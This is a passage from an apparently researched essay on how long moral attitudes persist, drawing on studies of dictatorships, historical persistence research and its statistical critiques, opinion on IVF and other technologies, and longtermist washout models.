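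The study is good evidence that a curriculum can change opinions, since students in neighbouring year groups otherwise had similar lives. But the students were among the country's most successful pupils, and Cantoni and colleagues questioned them within a few years of their leaving school. We don't yet know whether the effect will last until the students are fifty, or appear in their children.

Chinese families also kept some values that the state had tried to destroy. After 1949 the communists took land from the rural elite, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 they closed many schools and persecuted people from the wrong class. Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror, David Yang, Yang You and Weihong Zeng found in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020) that these policies made the next generation much more equal. Yet the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16 per cent more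 than other people, and they are more likely to accept inequality and to believe that hard work brings success.

These grandchildren may hold such views partly because they are richer, so the survey answers alone do not prove that families passed the values on. But their higher income also needs explaining, since the revolution took their grandparents' property. Alesina and colleagues think families handed down knowledge, attitudes and connections that the government could not confiscate.

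### Campaigns without a state behind them

A voluntary campaign can seldom fill a whole curriculum or silence its opponents, so its immediate effect will probably be smaller than these governments achieved. Even after twelve years of Nazi rule, about nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not meet the strict definition of a committed antisemite half a century later, though their average views were also more hostile to Jews than those of other cohorts. The modest results of modern lessons about alcohol and drugs are a more realistic guide to what a campaign can achieve by getting its message into schools.

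The regimes may be a poor guide to how long a campaign's effects will last. Both German dictatorships collapsed, and the governments that followed taught children something else. By contrast, no later government tried to undo women's suffrage. A campaign with a weaker effect than a dictatorship's could therefore have a more lasting one if its victory stays in place.

Evidence from East Germany also suggests that daily life under an institution can matter more than belief in its official message. About a fifth of the East Germans who later answered questions about their lives under communism had joined the protests or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. In 1997, on most of the five questions about financial security, even this group was more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide it. They had rejected the regime but kept some of the expectations they formed under it. This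 gives campaigns a reason to seek laws and services that people will come to rely on, as well as to argue for their principles.

Children in Nazi and communist schools had little choice about what they learned, whereas people who join a campaign usually choose to. People who choose a view may try harder to teach it to their children. They may also be unusual people whose children would have come to similar views without being taught them. None of these studies compares families that chose a belief with families that had one imposed by a state, so they cannot show whether chosen or imposed beliefs last longer.

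## Attitudes that lasted for centuries

The evidence from Germany and China covers one or two generations. Some economic historians claim to have traced attitudes that lasted for centuries, in one case from the Black Death to the Nazis. Critics think many of these results come from faulty statistics.

Nobody surveyed medieval townspeople, so researchers compare the present attitudes of places or peoples with different pasts, as in the study of former slave counties. They estimate an equation of the form

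attitude today = constant + b × past exposure + control variables + error

Each observation is a town, a country or a person whom the researchers can link to an ancestral group. The coefficient b is the difference in attitude associated with one more unit of exposure. Dividing b by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, gives a t-statistic. Researchers usually call a result significant if the t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2, since chance alone should produce a value that far from zero only about 5 per cent of the time.

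### Pogroms, slave raids, ploughs and missions

When plague reached Germany in 1348, Christians in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), studied 325 towns that had Jewish residents both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars. About 72 per cent had a pogrom in 1348–50. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in those towns as in the others, and in 1928 the Nazi Party's share of the vote was 1.5 times as high. That year the Nazis won 6.3 per cent of the vote in Würzburg, which had a plague-era pogrom, and 1 per cent in Aachen, which had none.

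The sixfold difference depends on a small number of attacks. Only about 20 of the towns had an attack in the 1920s, which implies that only about one of those 20 had no medieval pogrom. Two more attacks in towns without a medieval pogrom would have cut the ratio by more than half. The correlations are also weak. By themselves, medieval pogroms account for about 3 per cent of the variation between towns in attacks during the 1920s and less than 2 per cent in the 1928 Nazi vote.

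Even a weak link would be remarkable over the roughly 23 generations between the Black Death and the 1920s. For a tenth of the original gap between towns to survive, each generation would have had to keep about 90 per cent of the previous generation's gap. Jews were absent from many of the towns for centuries, so contact with them cannot have kept the hostility alive. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that local customs helped sustain it. Passion plays often portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968. Most of the towns were also small and took in few newcomers.

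In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) argue that four centuries of slave trading made suspicion a sensible habit. Raiders captured most of the early victims, but people later also kidnapped and sold their neighbours. In the 1840s a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had lost their freedom, and almost a fifth said that relatives or friends had sold them.

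Nunn and Wantchekon combined records of slave shipments with a 2005 survey of Africans. People from the ethnic groups that lost the most members to the slave trade had less trust in their relatives, neighbours and local government. The difference was modest. Each additional standard deviation of exposure to the trade was associated with a drop in trust of roughly a tenth to a sixth of a standard deviation.

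Groups that were already mistrustful might have sold more slaves. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast to predict how many slaves traders took from each group, and got similar results. To check that distance from the coast had not affected trust in some other way, they looked at Asia and Europe, where no such trade took place, and found no clear relationship between the two.

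They also separated the influence of people's inherited outlook from that of their surroundings. People who move away keep their outlook but no longer live under the same local courts and officials. The slave trade's effect on a person's ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as its effect on the place where the person now lived.

In *On the Origin of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, so in societies that used the plough, men worked the fields and women worked at home. This division of labour may then have turned into a belief about where women belong. In countries where people's ancestors had used the plough, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar countries. Among children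 of immigrants in Europe and the United States, those whose ancestors had used the plough also held less equal views about gender than others raised in the same country.

None of these attitudes came from a campaign. Christian missions are closer to advocacy, since missionaries set out to change people's beliefs. In *The Mission* (2019), Felipe Valencia Caicedo studied the settlements that Jesuits ran among the Guaraní people of South America from 1609 until the Spanish crown expelled the order in 1767. The Jesuits taught reading, writing and crafts as well as religion. About 250 years later, people in the former mission areas had 10 to 15 per cent more education and about 10 per cent higher incomes than people elsewhere in the region.

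Valencia Caicedo compared these areas with missions that the Jesuits soon abandoned and with missions run by Franciscans. The abandoned missions had no similar advantage, which suggests that the Jesuits had not simply chosen better land. The Franciscans also converted the Guaraní but put less emphasis on schooling, so the lasting difference seems to come more from practical teaching than from preaching. However, the difference is in education and income, and people's moral views cannot be inferred from it.

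Another study by Nunn, *Religious Conversion in Colonial Africa* (2010), measured belief directly and found that descendants of the ethnic groups that had the most contact with missionaries were more likely to call themselves Christian. However, *The economics of missionary expansion* (Jedwab, Meier zu Selhausen and Moradi, 2022) shows that missionaries in Africa went first to healthier, richer and more accessible places, so some differences that researchers credit to missions may have existed before the missionaries arrived.

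### When old attitudes fade

The plague-era hatred persisted more strongly in some cities than in others. Voigtländer and Voth found a weaker link between medieval and modern antisemitism in cities in the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance in northern Germany, in southern cities that were open to trade, and in cities that grew rapidly after 1750. A city that depends on trade loses more business by being hostile to outsiders, so parents there had less reason to pass the hostility on. In fast-growing cities, many residents' ancestors had lived somewhere else in 1349.

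*Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) offers a more general explanation. Copying one's ancestors is useful when life stays much the same, because their habits will still work, but those habits are a poor guide when conditions keep changing. Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors lived with more variation now think tradition is less important, and their customs have changed more over time.

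Migration is a more direct test, because it puts people with different inherited attitudes under the same laws and schools. Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, used the General Social Survey to follow the descendants of immigrants to the United States up to the fourth generation. They measured how quickly each group's attitudes approached the American norm.

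Deep religious beliefs, political orientation and some views on family and morality converged most slowly. Attitudes to cooperation, children's independence and premarital sex were among the fastest to converge. Studies that stop at immigrants' children, as the plough study does, make attitudes look more persistent than studies that include later generations.

The quick convergence on cooperation, which includes trusting other people, is hard to reconcile with a mistrust that lasts for more than a century in Africa. Mistrust may last as long as the conditions around it do. Nunn and Wantchekon describe how this could happen. Mistrustful citizens choose weaker institutions, weak institutions let people cheat, and cheating justifies the mistrust. A family that emigrates leaves this cycle, although its members may stay suspicious for a generation or two.

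### Patterns on a map

The economist Morgan Kelly made the most serious criticism of this research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Nearby places tend to resemble each other, whatever a researcher measures. Kelly asks readers to picture income as height on a map. Rich towns usually have rich neighbours, so the map shows broad hills and valleys. If an unrelated variable, such as medieval heresy trials, were mapped the same way, some of its hills would probably line up with hills or valleys on the income map. A standard regression treats every town as separate evidence, so it can count a few chance overlaps as hundreds of confirmations.

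Kelly simulated this by regressing one random pattern on another, unrelated one, with both measured at 200 points on a square. When the similarity between points disappeared over a tenth of the square's width, about 20 per cent of the regressions had a t-statistic above 2. When it extended over three-tenths of the width, nearly half did, and 5 per cent had a t-statistic of at least 5.5. Real places cluster together, which makes the problem worse. When the simulation used the locations of historical African ethnic groups, and similarity extended about 1,000 kilometres, almost a quarter of the regressions between unrelated patterns had a t-statistic above 5.

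Kelly then re-tested 27 published studies and found that only about a quarter of the results were robust. In most of the studies, random noise with a similar geographical pattern fitted the modern data better than the historical variable did. He usually tested the first main regression in each paper, before the control variables were added, so the later regressions may have been sounder. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly added simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

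In a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) used regressions with each study's full set of controls. They added terms for broad geographic patterns, then divided the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and treated each block as roughly one independent piece of evidence. With four blocks, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to count as significant.

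The table shows their results for the four main studies and for Giuliano and Nunn. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Past exposure and present outcome | Observations | Original p-value | With simple map trends | With full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague-era pogroms and Nazi vote | 320 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
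| Slave trade and trust in neighbours | 17,644 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Plough use and women's employment | 139 | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Distance from a Jesuit mission and literacy | 548 | 0.024 | 0.193 | 0.51 |
| Unstable climate and importance of tradition | 72 | 0.011 | 0.280 | 0.07 |

None of the five studies passes the usual threshold for statistical significance after the full correction, and only two of the 30 that Conley and Kelly examined do. The pogrom and climate studies were the next closest. The mission study did worst on another check, in which Conley and Kelly replaced the real distances with invented ones that had a similar geographical pattern. Under the original method, 59 per cent of these invented variables appeared significant. The link between slavery in American counties and white attitudes today also weakened, with its p-value rising from 0.013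 to 0.20.

These figures do not show that the past had no effect. Conley and Kelly say that its legacy could be overwhelming or trivial, and that they cannot tell which from the data. Even a real effect is hard to detect when a continent is treated as four pieces of evidence. Controlling for location also discards some of the real differences in exposure to the slave trade, because the trade followed the coast. The trade's link with mistrust survived controls for simple geographic trends, and disappeared only when Conley and Kelly added more flexible trends and separate controls for three West African regions.

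### The replies

Hans-Joachim Voth, co-author of the pogrom study, defends the field in *Persistence* (Voth 2020). He accepts that researchers often credit the wrong cause and that "p-hacking", or trying different analyses until one looks significant, is common. But he questions the validity of the recent critiques and concludes that persistence is real. He wants researchers to focus on how it works and when it breaks down. In the version published as a book chapter, he also warns against a "ritualistic invocation of cultural mechanisms" when economic geography might explain the same facts.

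Conley and Kelly re-tested one main regression from each paper, and they stress that the other regressions may be sounder. Some of the original studies include comparisons that broad geographic patterns cannot easily explain. Voigtländer and Voth matched towns only a few miles apart, one with a plague-era pogrom and one without. Nunn and Wantchekon could distinguish people's ancestry from the place where they lived. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn compared children of immigrants within one country, who share its economy and laws. But geography could still affect this last comparison, because immigrants from neighbouring countries have much in common besides their ancestors' farming tools.

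The two sides have moved closer on method. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, show that strong similarity between neighbouring places can produce false results even after the usual corrections. Voth, a defender of persistence research, has since helped to write software that applies their tests (Becker, Boll and Voth 2026, *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*). He therefore now accepts that the problem is serious enough to need routine checks. Researchers still disagree about how many of the famous results will survive such checks.

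### The legacies that vanished

The published studies would overrepresent attitudes that lasted even if their statistics were perfect. Researchers look for events that still seem to matter, and a paper reporting that a medieval dispute left no trace is hard to publish. As a result, readers seldom learn how many attitudes disappeared.

A hypothetical example shows how this combines with Kelly's problem. Suppose researchers test 200 past events, of which 20 still affect attitudes, and they detect 16 of those. If their tests wrongly pass 5 per cent of the other 180, that adds 9 false results, so 16 of 25 positive findings are correct. But Conley and Kelly report that the typical study's original method passed 27 per cent of invented variables. At that rate, there would be about 49 false results, and only 16 of 65 positive findings would be correct. In both cases, nobody could learn from the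 positive findings alone that 90 per cent of the events had left no effect.

It would be better to list past events before looking at any modern data, then report the result for every event. Measuring the same attitude at several dates would also help, since most studies compare only the distant past with the present. How persistent effects grow and shrink over time still needs systematic study, according to Effective Thesis, an organisation that coaches students on research topics.

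### Persuasion compared with livelihood and violence

This research can show at most that some attitudes last for centuries. It cannot show how often they do, so campaigners cannot use it to estimate how likely the attitudes they promote are to last.

Most of the attitudes also came from long experience, whereas campaigns rely on persuasion. Farmers saw men plough every season for hundreds of years, and the belief about women's place grew out of that work. People learned mistrust from the real danger of the slave trade, which lasted some four centuries. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that the length of such a shock matters, and contrast the slave trade with the 45 years of East German communism, whose effects economists once expected to fade within a few decades. Few campaigns last as long as 45 years. On this reasoning, their effects should fade sooner, unless they change how people live.

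The missions are the best comparison with advocacy, though the Jesuits governed whole settlements for a century and a half and had far more control over daily life than any campaign group. The religious conversions in Africa are closer to ordinary persuasion, but they also left churches that have kept teaching each new generation. Much of the first missionaries' apparent lasting effect may therefore be the work of their successors. An anti-slavery society that closed after winning left no such teachers, although its law remained.

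Giuliano and Nunn's theory gives a reason to expect attitudes to persist less in future. Work, technology and family life have changed faster over the past century than the climate usually did between 500 and 1900. If people rely less on tradition when their world differs from their parents', views won by a campaign today may not last as long as those of a medieval town.

The immigrant evidence partly counters this, since some views on family and morality changed slowly even after people moved to another country. That slowness could help a moral change last once families have adopted it, but it also makes the views that a campaign is trying to replace harder to change.

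## Opinions about technologies before and after they arrived

Slavery, drink and cruelty to animals already existed when people argued about them, but people also form moral views about technologies that do not exist yet. Those views face an extra test when the technology arrives. The best-recorded case is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in a woman's womb. The first baby conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978, after about ten years of work by the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe.

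### Test-tube babies before and after 1978

The usual evidence that Americans once rejected IVF is a 1969 Harris poll. Bailey's *From yuck to yippee* reports that a majority thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In August 1978, a few days after the first IVF baby was born, 60 per cent told Gallup they favoured the procedure. Bailey concludes that revulsion gave way to approval as soon as there was a healthy baby. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes this, arguing that people approved from the start and that commentators invented a turnaround to suggest the public will also get used to cloning.

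The two polls cannot settle the dispute because their questions differed. *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of a history of IVF, says the 1969 result also covered artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood. Gallup described an operation on a married couple using their own egg and sperm, then gave one argument for it and one against.

Support for in vitro fertilization varied greatly with the details in the question. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for an official American inquiry, includes a Harris survey of 1,501 women from the same week as Gallup's. In it, 52 per cent approved of the procedure, but 85 per cent thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. The figure was 21 per cent for unmarried couples and 11 per cent for gay people.

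Many of the people questioned in 1969 had probably never thought about IVF. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the inquiry that concern about it had stayed within small, well-informed elites until 1978. Even the *Hastings Center Report*, a journal meant to bring such problems to a wider public, published no article on human IVF in its first eight years. After the first IVF baby was born, 93 per cent of Americans had heard of her.

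People often answer survey questions on subjects they know nothing about. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same Americans' answers to policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Typically, only about 65% took the same side from one interview to the next, when 50% would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and made one up on the spot. If many people asked about IVF in 1969 also had no real opinion, much of the apparent turnaround was people forming their first one.

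The change since 1978 is better documented. The table compares the 1978 polls with Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, from May 2024.

| Americans' views | In favour, or acceptable (%) | Against, or wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IVF, 1978 (all adults) | 60 | 27 |
| IVF, 2024 (all adults) | 82 | 10 |
| Discarding embryos, 1978 (women only) | 45 | 40 |
| Destroying embryos, 2024 (all adults) | 49 | 43 |

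Support also grew in Australia, where pollsters repeated the same question. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001.

Some of the American rise could be due to younger cohorts replacing older ones. In 1978, 71 per cent of adults under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 50 and over. If nobody had changed their mind and every later cohort had matched the under-30s of 1978, support would now be about 71 per cent. The remaining 11 points of current support must come from people changing their minds, from still more favourable younger cohorts, or from the different survey question.

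Acceptance of IVF depended partly on Louise Brown's health. In the Harris survey, 63 per cent of women wanted to prohibit IVF until further tests had shown its effect on birth defects. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, doctors ran more than 60 tests on Brown in her first days, and a newspaper group would pay her parents the full price for their story only if she had no serious disability. Brown has said it is hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with one.

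Edwards and Steptoe also campaigned for their work. Edwards had argued with ethicists, lawyers and theologians for years, and both men helped make a television documentary that showed the baby at six weeks old. *Looking into the Test Tube* argues that the film linked IVF with family happiness while people were still forming opinions about it. But Gallup had found majority support in the United States before the film existed, so the birth and the news coverage probably did more than the film to win Americans over.

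### What became of the early objections

The physician Leon Kass and the theologian Paul Ramsey attacked IVF in American medical journals in the early 1970s. Ramsey thought it should not be allowed, "not now, not ever". The philosopher LeRoy Walters reviewed the ethical literature for the official inquiry and ranked twelve issues by how often they came up. Risks to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and the unnaturalness of the method ninth.

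Healthy births weakened the argument about risk, but they could not settle what people owe an embryo. The balance of opinion on that question was almost the same in 2024 as among women in 1978. Some of this stable division may come from people who answer without holding a real opinion, as Converse described. When AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) offered a middle option, 4 in 10 adults neither favoured nor opposed a ban on destroying embryos.

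The Catholic Church kept its position but did not persuade most of its members. It had already called IVF illicit in 1978, when 56 per cent of American Catholics favoured it. By 2025 only 15 per cent called it morally wrong, according to Pew Research Center figures in LifeSiteNews' *Majority of Americans support abortion, assisted suicide, homosexuality* (2026). In July 2026 the American bishops opposed a government plan to expand insurance cover for IVF. The church's reasons include the destruction of embryos and the separation of procreation from sex within marriage, according to Catholic Standard's *USCCB urges Trump administration to ‘advance real solutions’ instead of IVF* (2026).

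Opponents have had more lasting success with government policy. Under pressure from anti-abortion groups, Congress stopped federal funding for clinical research on embryos in 1974, and Medical Xpress (2017) reported that researchers still could not get federal money for it. The policy may have had some public support, since 50 per cent of women in the 1978 Harris survey opposed federal funding for IVF research and 42 per cent supported it.

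The argument about embryos has recently gained ground in law and government. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law. Clinics stopped offering IVF until legislators protected them from prosecution a few weeks later. *Embryo personhood, once on the margins of abortion debates, is moving closer* (Cromer, 2026) describes a federal funding notice from June 2026 that calls frozen embryos "children who already exist and are in need of a family".

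The early critics of IVF were only partly responsible for this. The movement against abortion had its own churches, donors and lawyers, and would probably have applied its beliefs to frozen embryos anyway. Ramsey himself cited the country's division over abortion as a reason to reject IVF. But his writing is still used. Americans United for Life's *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) reissued his testimony more than forty years after he gave it.

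### Genetically modified food

European opinion turned against genetically modified (GM) food after the products arrived. British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and at first it sold well. That year the British government also admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying beef was safe. Unlabelled GM soya then began to arrive from the United States, and environmental groups campaigned against it. By 1999 the supermarkets had withdrawn the purée, and European governments were blocking approvals of new GM crops.

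Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, found that most Europeans who had a view supported GM food in 1996, but by 1999 supporters had lost their clear majority. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell and colleagues, 2010) found that 23 per cent of people thought the development of GM food should be encouraged, while 61 per cent disagreed.

Public concern may have faded since. In 2010, 66 per cent of Europeans said they were worried about GM ingredients in food. In 2019, 27 per cent picked them as a concern, but the question was different because respondents had to choose from a list of topics. The restrictions have continued since the controversy peaked. When the European Union let its members ban the growing of GM crops in 2015, more than half of them did so in all or part of their territory.

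Shoppers had little direct experience that could have changed their minds. A couple who have a baby through IVF can see its benefit, but GM soya looks and tastes like any other soya, and most of the early benefits went to farmers. Americans have eaten GM food since the 1990s, yet the share who thought it worse for health than other food rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 49 per cent in 2018 in Pew surveys.

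### Nanotechnology, robots and self-driving cars

Researchers were able to study opinions about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, before most people had formed one. Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, surveyed about 1,850 Americans, over 80 per cent of whom had heard little or nothing about the technology. The researchers gave half the participants a short, balanced account of its possible risks and benefits and told the others almost nothing.

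They also measured respondents' general values. Among respondents who had not read the account, those who favoured free markets and traditional authority judged nanotechnology much as those with egalitarian and communal values did. Among those who had read it, an estimated 86 per cent of the free-market group thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23 per cent of the egalitarian group. The groups diverged because each interpreted the same facts to fit what it already believed about industry and the environment.

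This division never became a national dispute. Companies put nanoparticles into sunscreens and clothing with little public argument, and few people had reason to think about them. Kahan's experiment shows how opinion could have divided if campaigners or politicians had taken up the subject. It also suggests that a campaign about an unfamiliar technology may mainly stir up loyalties people already have.

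Europeans' opinion of robots worsened as robots became more common. The share with a positive view fell from 70 per cent in 2012 to 64 per cent in 2014 and 61 per cent in 2017, when Eurobarometer added artificial intelligence to the question. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel (2019) analysed more than 80,000 interviews from these surveys and found the clearest decline in attitudes to robots at work. People may have liked the idea of a helpful machine but worried once it might affect their jobs.

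Attitudes to self-driving cars have followed the news more than any steady trend. In surveys by the American motoring association AAA, the share of drivers afraid to ride in one fell from 78 to 63 per cent during 2017. It rose to 73 per cent in spring 2018, after a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It was 55 per cent in 2022, 68 per cent in 2023 and 61 per cent in 2025. Most respondents had never been in such a car, so their answers were mainly reactions to what other people reported.

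### Opinions that changed without any contact

Attitudes can also shift before a technology reaches the public. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *America* (1986) found that 84 per cent of Americans approved of altering human cells to stop children inheriting a usually fatal disease, and 44 per cent approved of doing so to raise their intelligence. A 1992 survey gave almost the same results. In January 2016, when scientists already had tools that could edit the genes of embryos, a STAT and Harvard poll (2016) found that only 26 per cent wanted to legalise changing unborn babies' genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, and 11 per cent to improve intelligence or physical traits.

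The surveys worded their questions differently, so we can't tell how much opinion changed. "Unborn babies" sounds more alarming than "human cells", and people may approve of a treatment without wanting to legalise it yet. But if a few words can change the answers this much, the earlier approval was a poor guide to what people would accept in practice.

Opinion on human cloning has hardly changed. In a 1997 poll cited by the Center for Genetics and Society, 89 per cent of Americans called it morally unacceptable. In 2026 only 9 per cent told Gallup it was acceptable, according to Christianity Daily's *Americans Becoming More Conservative on Sexual Ethics and Social Issues, Gallup Finds* (2026). No child has been cloned, so we don't know whether opinion would change if one were. Animals have been cloned, but acceptance of cloning them fell from 40 per cent in 2018 to 27 per cent in 2026, so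 a technology's existence is not enough to make people accept it.

### What experience does to an opinion

Attitudes predict behaviour better when they come from direct experience. In *On the consistency between attitudes and behavior* (1977), the psychologists Dennis Regan and Russell Fazio introduced students to several kinds of puzzle. Some students tried the puzzles themselves, while others only saw solved examples and heard them described. All the students rated how interesting each kind was and then had time to play with whichever they liked. The correlation between ratings and play averaged about 0.5 among students who had tried the puzzles and about 0.2 among the others.

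Regan and Fazio also studied a housing shortage at their university, where some new students had to sleep on temporary beds. These students were no more critical of the shortage than students with proper rooms, but their opinions were much better predictors of whether they would act, for example by signing a petition. Experience therefore does not necessarily make people more favourable. By the same reasoning, when 53 per cent of Americans said in 1978 that they would use IVF if they needed it, their answers were a weak guide to what they would do.

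People can also come to support a change simply because it has taken effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared opinions in the days just before and after three changes. San Franciscans became more supportive of a ban on plastic water bottles once it began, and Americans viewed Donald Trump more favourably once he became president. After Ontario banned smoking in certain places, smokers recalled having smoked less in those places than they had reported before the ban. Laurin attributes these shifts to people coming to accept a situation once it is real and they have to live with it.

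Her comparisons cover only days, so they cannot show that such a change lasts. Trump's national approval rating fell over the following months. European opinion of GM food also did not improve after it arrived, perhaps because shoppers could still refuse it and governments could still ban it. Rationalisation may have increased support for IVF in its first weeks, but it is unlikely to explain why support kept growing for decades.

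### Using a technology and owing it something

Nearly all of these surveys asked whether people should use a technology. The answer depends heavily on the technology's benefits and risks, and experience can provide evidence about both. Opinions about whether people owe duties to the technology itself are different, because those duties may burden users and the technology may be unable to show that it has interests.

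Of the cases here, embryos are the closest comparison to surveys on the moral standing of AI, because IVF creates them and people disagree about whether they matter for their own sake. IVF has become ordinary after nearly half a century of successful treatment, with about 100,000 births in the United States in 2024, but Americans are no closer to agreeing about embryos. Parents who are grateful for a child born through IVF can still disagree about the moral status of the remaining frozen embryos.

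## The argument that values work washes out

Some people who want to improve the distant future think that trying to change moral values is a poor way to do it, because the effects wash out. Washout is the shrinking of an action's effect toward zero as later causes override it or as the same change would have come anyway. The argument has four steps:

1. Later events can undo a change, as the Depression helped to undo Prohibition.
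2. A campaign that gains ground gives its opponents a reason to organise.
3. If the same change would have come later anyway, the campaign's effect ends on the date when it would have come.
4. Any of these things can happen in any year, so the expected effect shrinks as time passes.

"Expected" here means the average over everything that might happen. One campaign's effect may survive intact for centuries while another's vanishes in a decade.

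### How fast an effect shrinks

Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that people reverse a change and a 1 per cent chance that it would have happened without the campaign. Together these remove about 2 per cent of the remaining expected effect each year, so the share left after t years is 0.98^t, or 36 per cent after 50 years and 13 per cent after 100. This is about the same as if each 25-year generation kept 60 per cent of a gap. Added up over the whole future, the effect equals 50 years at full strength (1 ÷ 0.02), however long society lasts.

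The result is very different if the loss slows down or stops.

| Yearly loss | Left after 50 years (%) | 100 years | 200 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 36 | 13 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 2% for 50 years, then 0.2% | 36 | 33 | 27 | 15 |
| 2% for 50 years, then none | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

All three rows are identical for the first 50 years, about as long as the General Social Survey has existed, so half a century of polling cannot show which row describes a moral change.

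Uncertainty about the rate also slows the expected loss. If the yearly loss is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the expected share left after 500 years is 30 per cent, nearly all of it from the chance that the rate is low. If the yearly loss were known to be 1.05 per cent, the average of the two rates, only half a per cent would be left.

Nobody seems to have measured the yearly rate for moral attitudes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also uses 2 per cent, but for the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help to predict a policy's effects. Forecasters' estimates of catastrophe and explosive economic growth implied a yearly chance nearer 0.2 per cent. At that rate, it would take about 350 years for the chance of such a change to reach 50 per cent.

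### Tarsney's model

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, turns the washout argument into a mathematical test of longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. Tarsney imagines a donor deciding how to spend $1 million. Funding public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, while funding research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

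To estimate how much the donation raises the chance of survival, Tarsney supposes that all human work over those thousand years could raise it by one percentage point. The donation buys two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He means this to be a very cautious figure.

After the first thousand years, what he calls exogenous nullifying events can cancel the difference the donor made. A negative one destroys a civilisation that had survived. A positive one creates a civilisation where humanity had died out, for instance because another intelligent species evolves. After either, it no longer matters whether humanity got through the first thousand years. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). In the simpler of his two versions, people stay on Earth and civilisation produces a constant value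 v each year until time T, when the planet becomes uninhabitable. The expected value of the research is then

p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

When T is very long, this is close to p × v / r, so halving r doubles the value. With v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year and T at 500 million years, the research beats public health only if nullifying events happen less than about once every 83 million years (r below about 0.000000012). In the other version, civilisation spreads through space and the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. The research then beats public health if nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (r below 0.000135).

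Tarsney thinks we shouldn't pick a single value of r. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is a millionth or less, those possibilities alone make the research worth about 47 times as much as public health. This answers the objection to longtermism, but he worries that the answer relies on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

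The model is less favourable to values work. Tarsney counts recognition of the moral status of a class of beings among the differences people might hope to make last. But he suspects that r is significantly higher for social values than for extinction, because people can undo a change in values fairly easily, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails. After a thousand years, when his model starts counting effects, less than two billionths of an effect would remain at a loss of 2 per cent a year, compared with 37 per cent at a loss of 0.1 per cent a year.

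In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill replies that the effect of preventing extinction can wash out too. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, there is a one-in-four chance that no other civilisation would replace ours, so only a quarter of the apparent benefit of preventing extinction comes from there being any civilisation at all. The rest depends on whether humans would use the future better than their replacements, which is partly a question about values.

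### A century of close referendums

The best measurement of washout concerns laws. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Proposals that barely passed and those that barely failed should be alike in most other ways, so later differences between the two groups are probably effects of the vote.

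Passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed.

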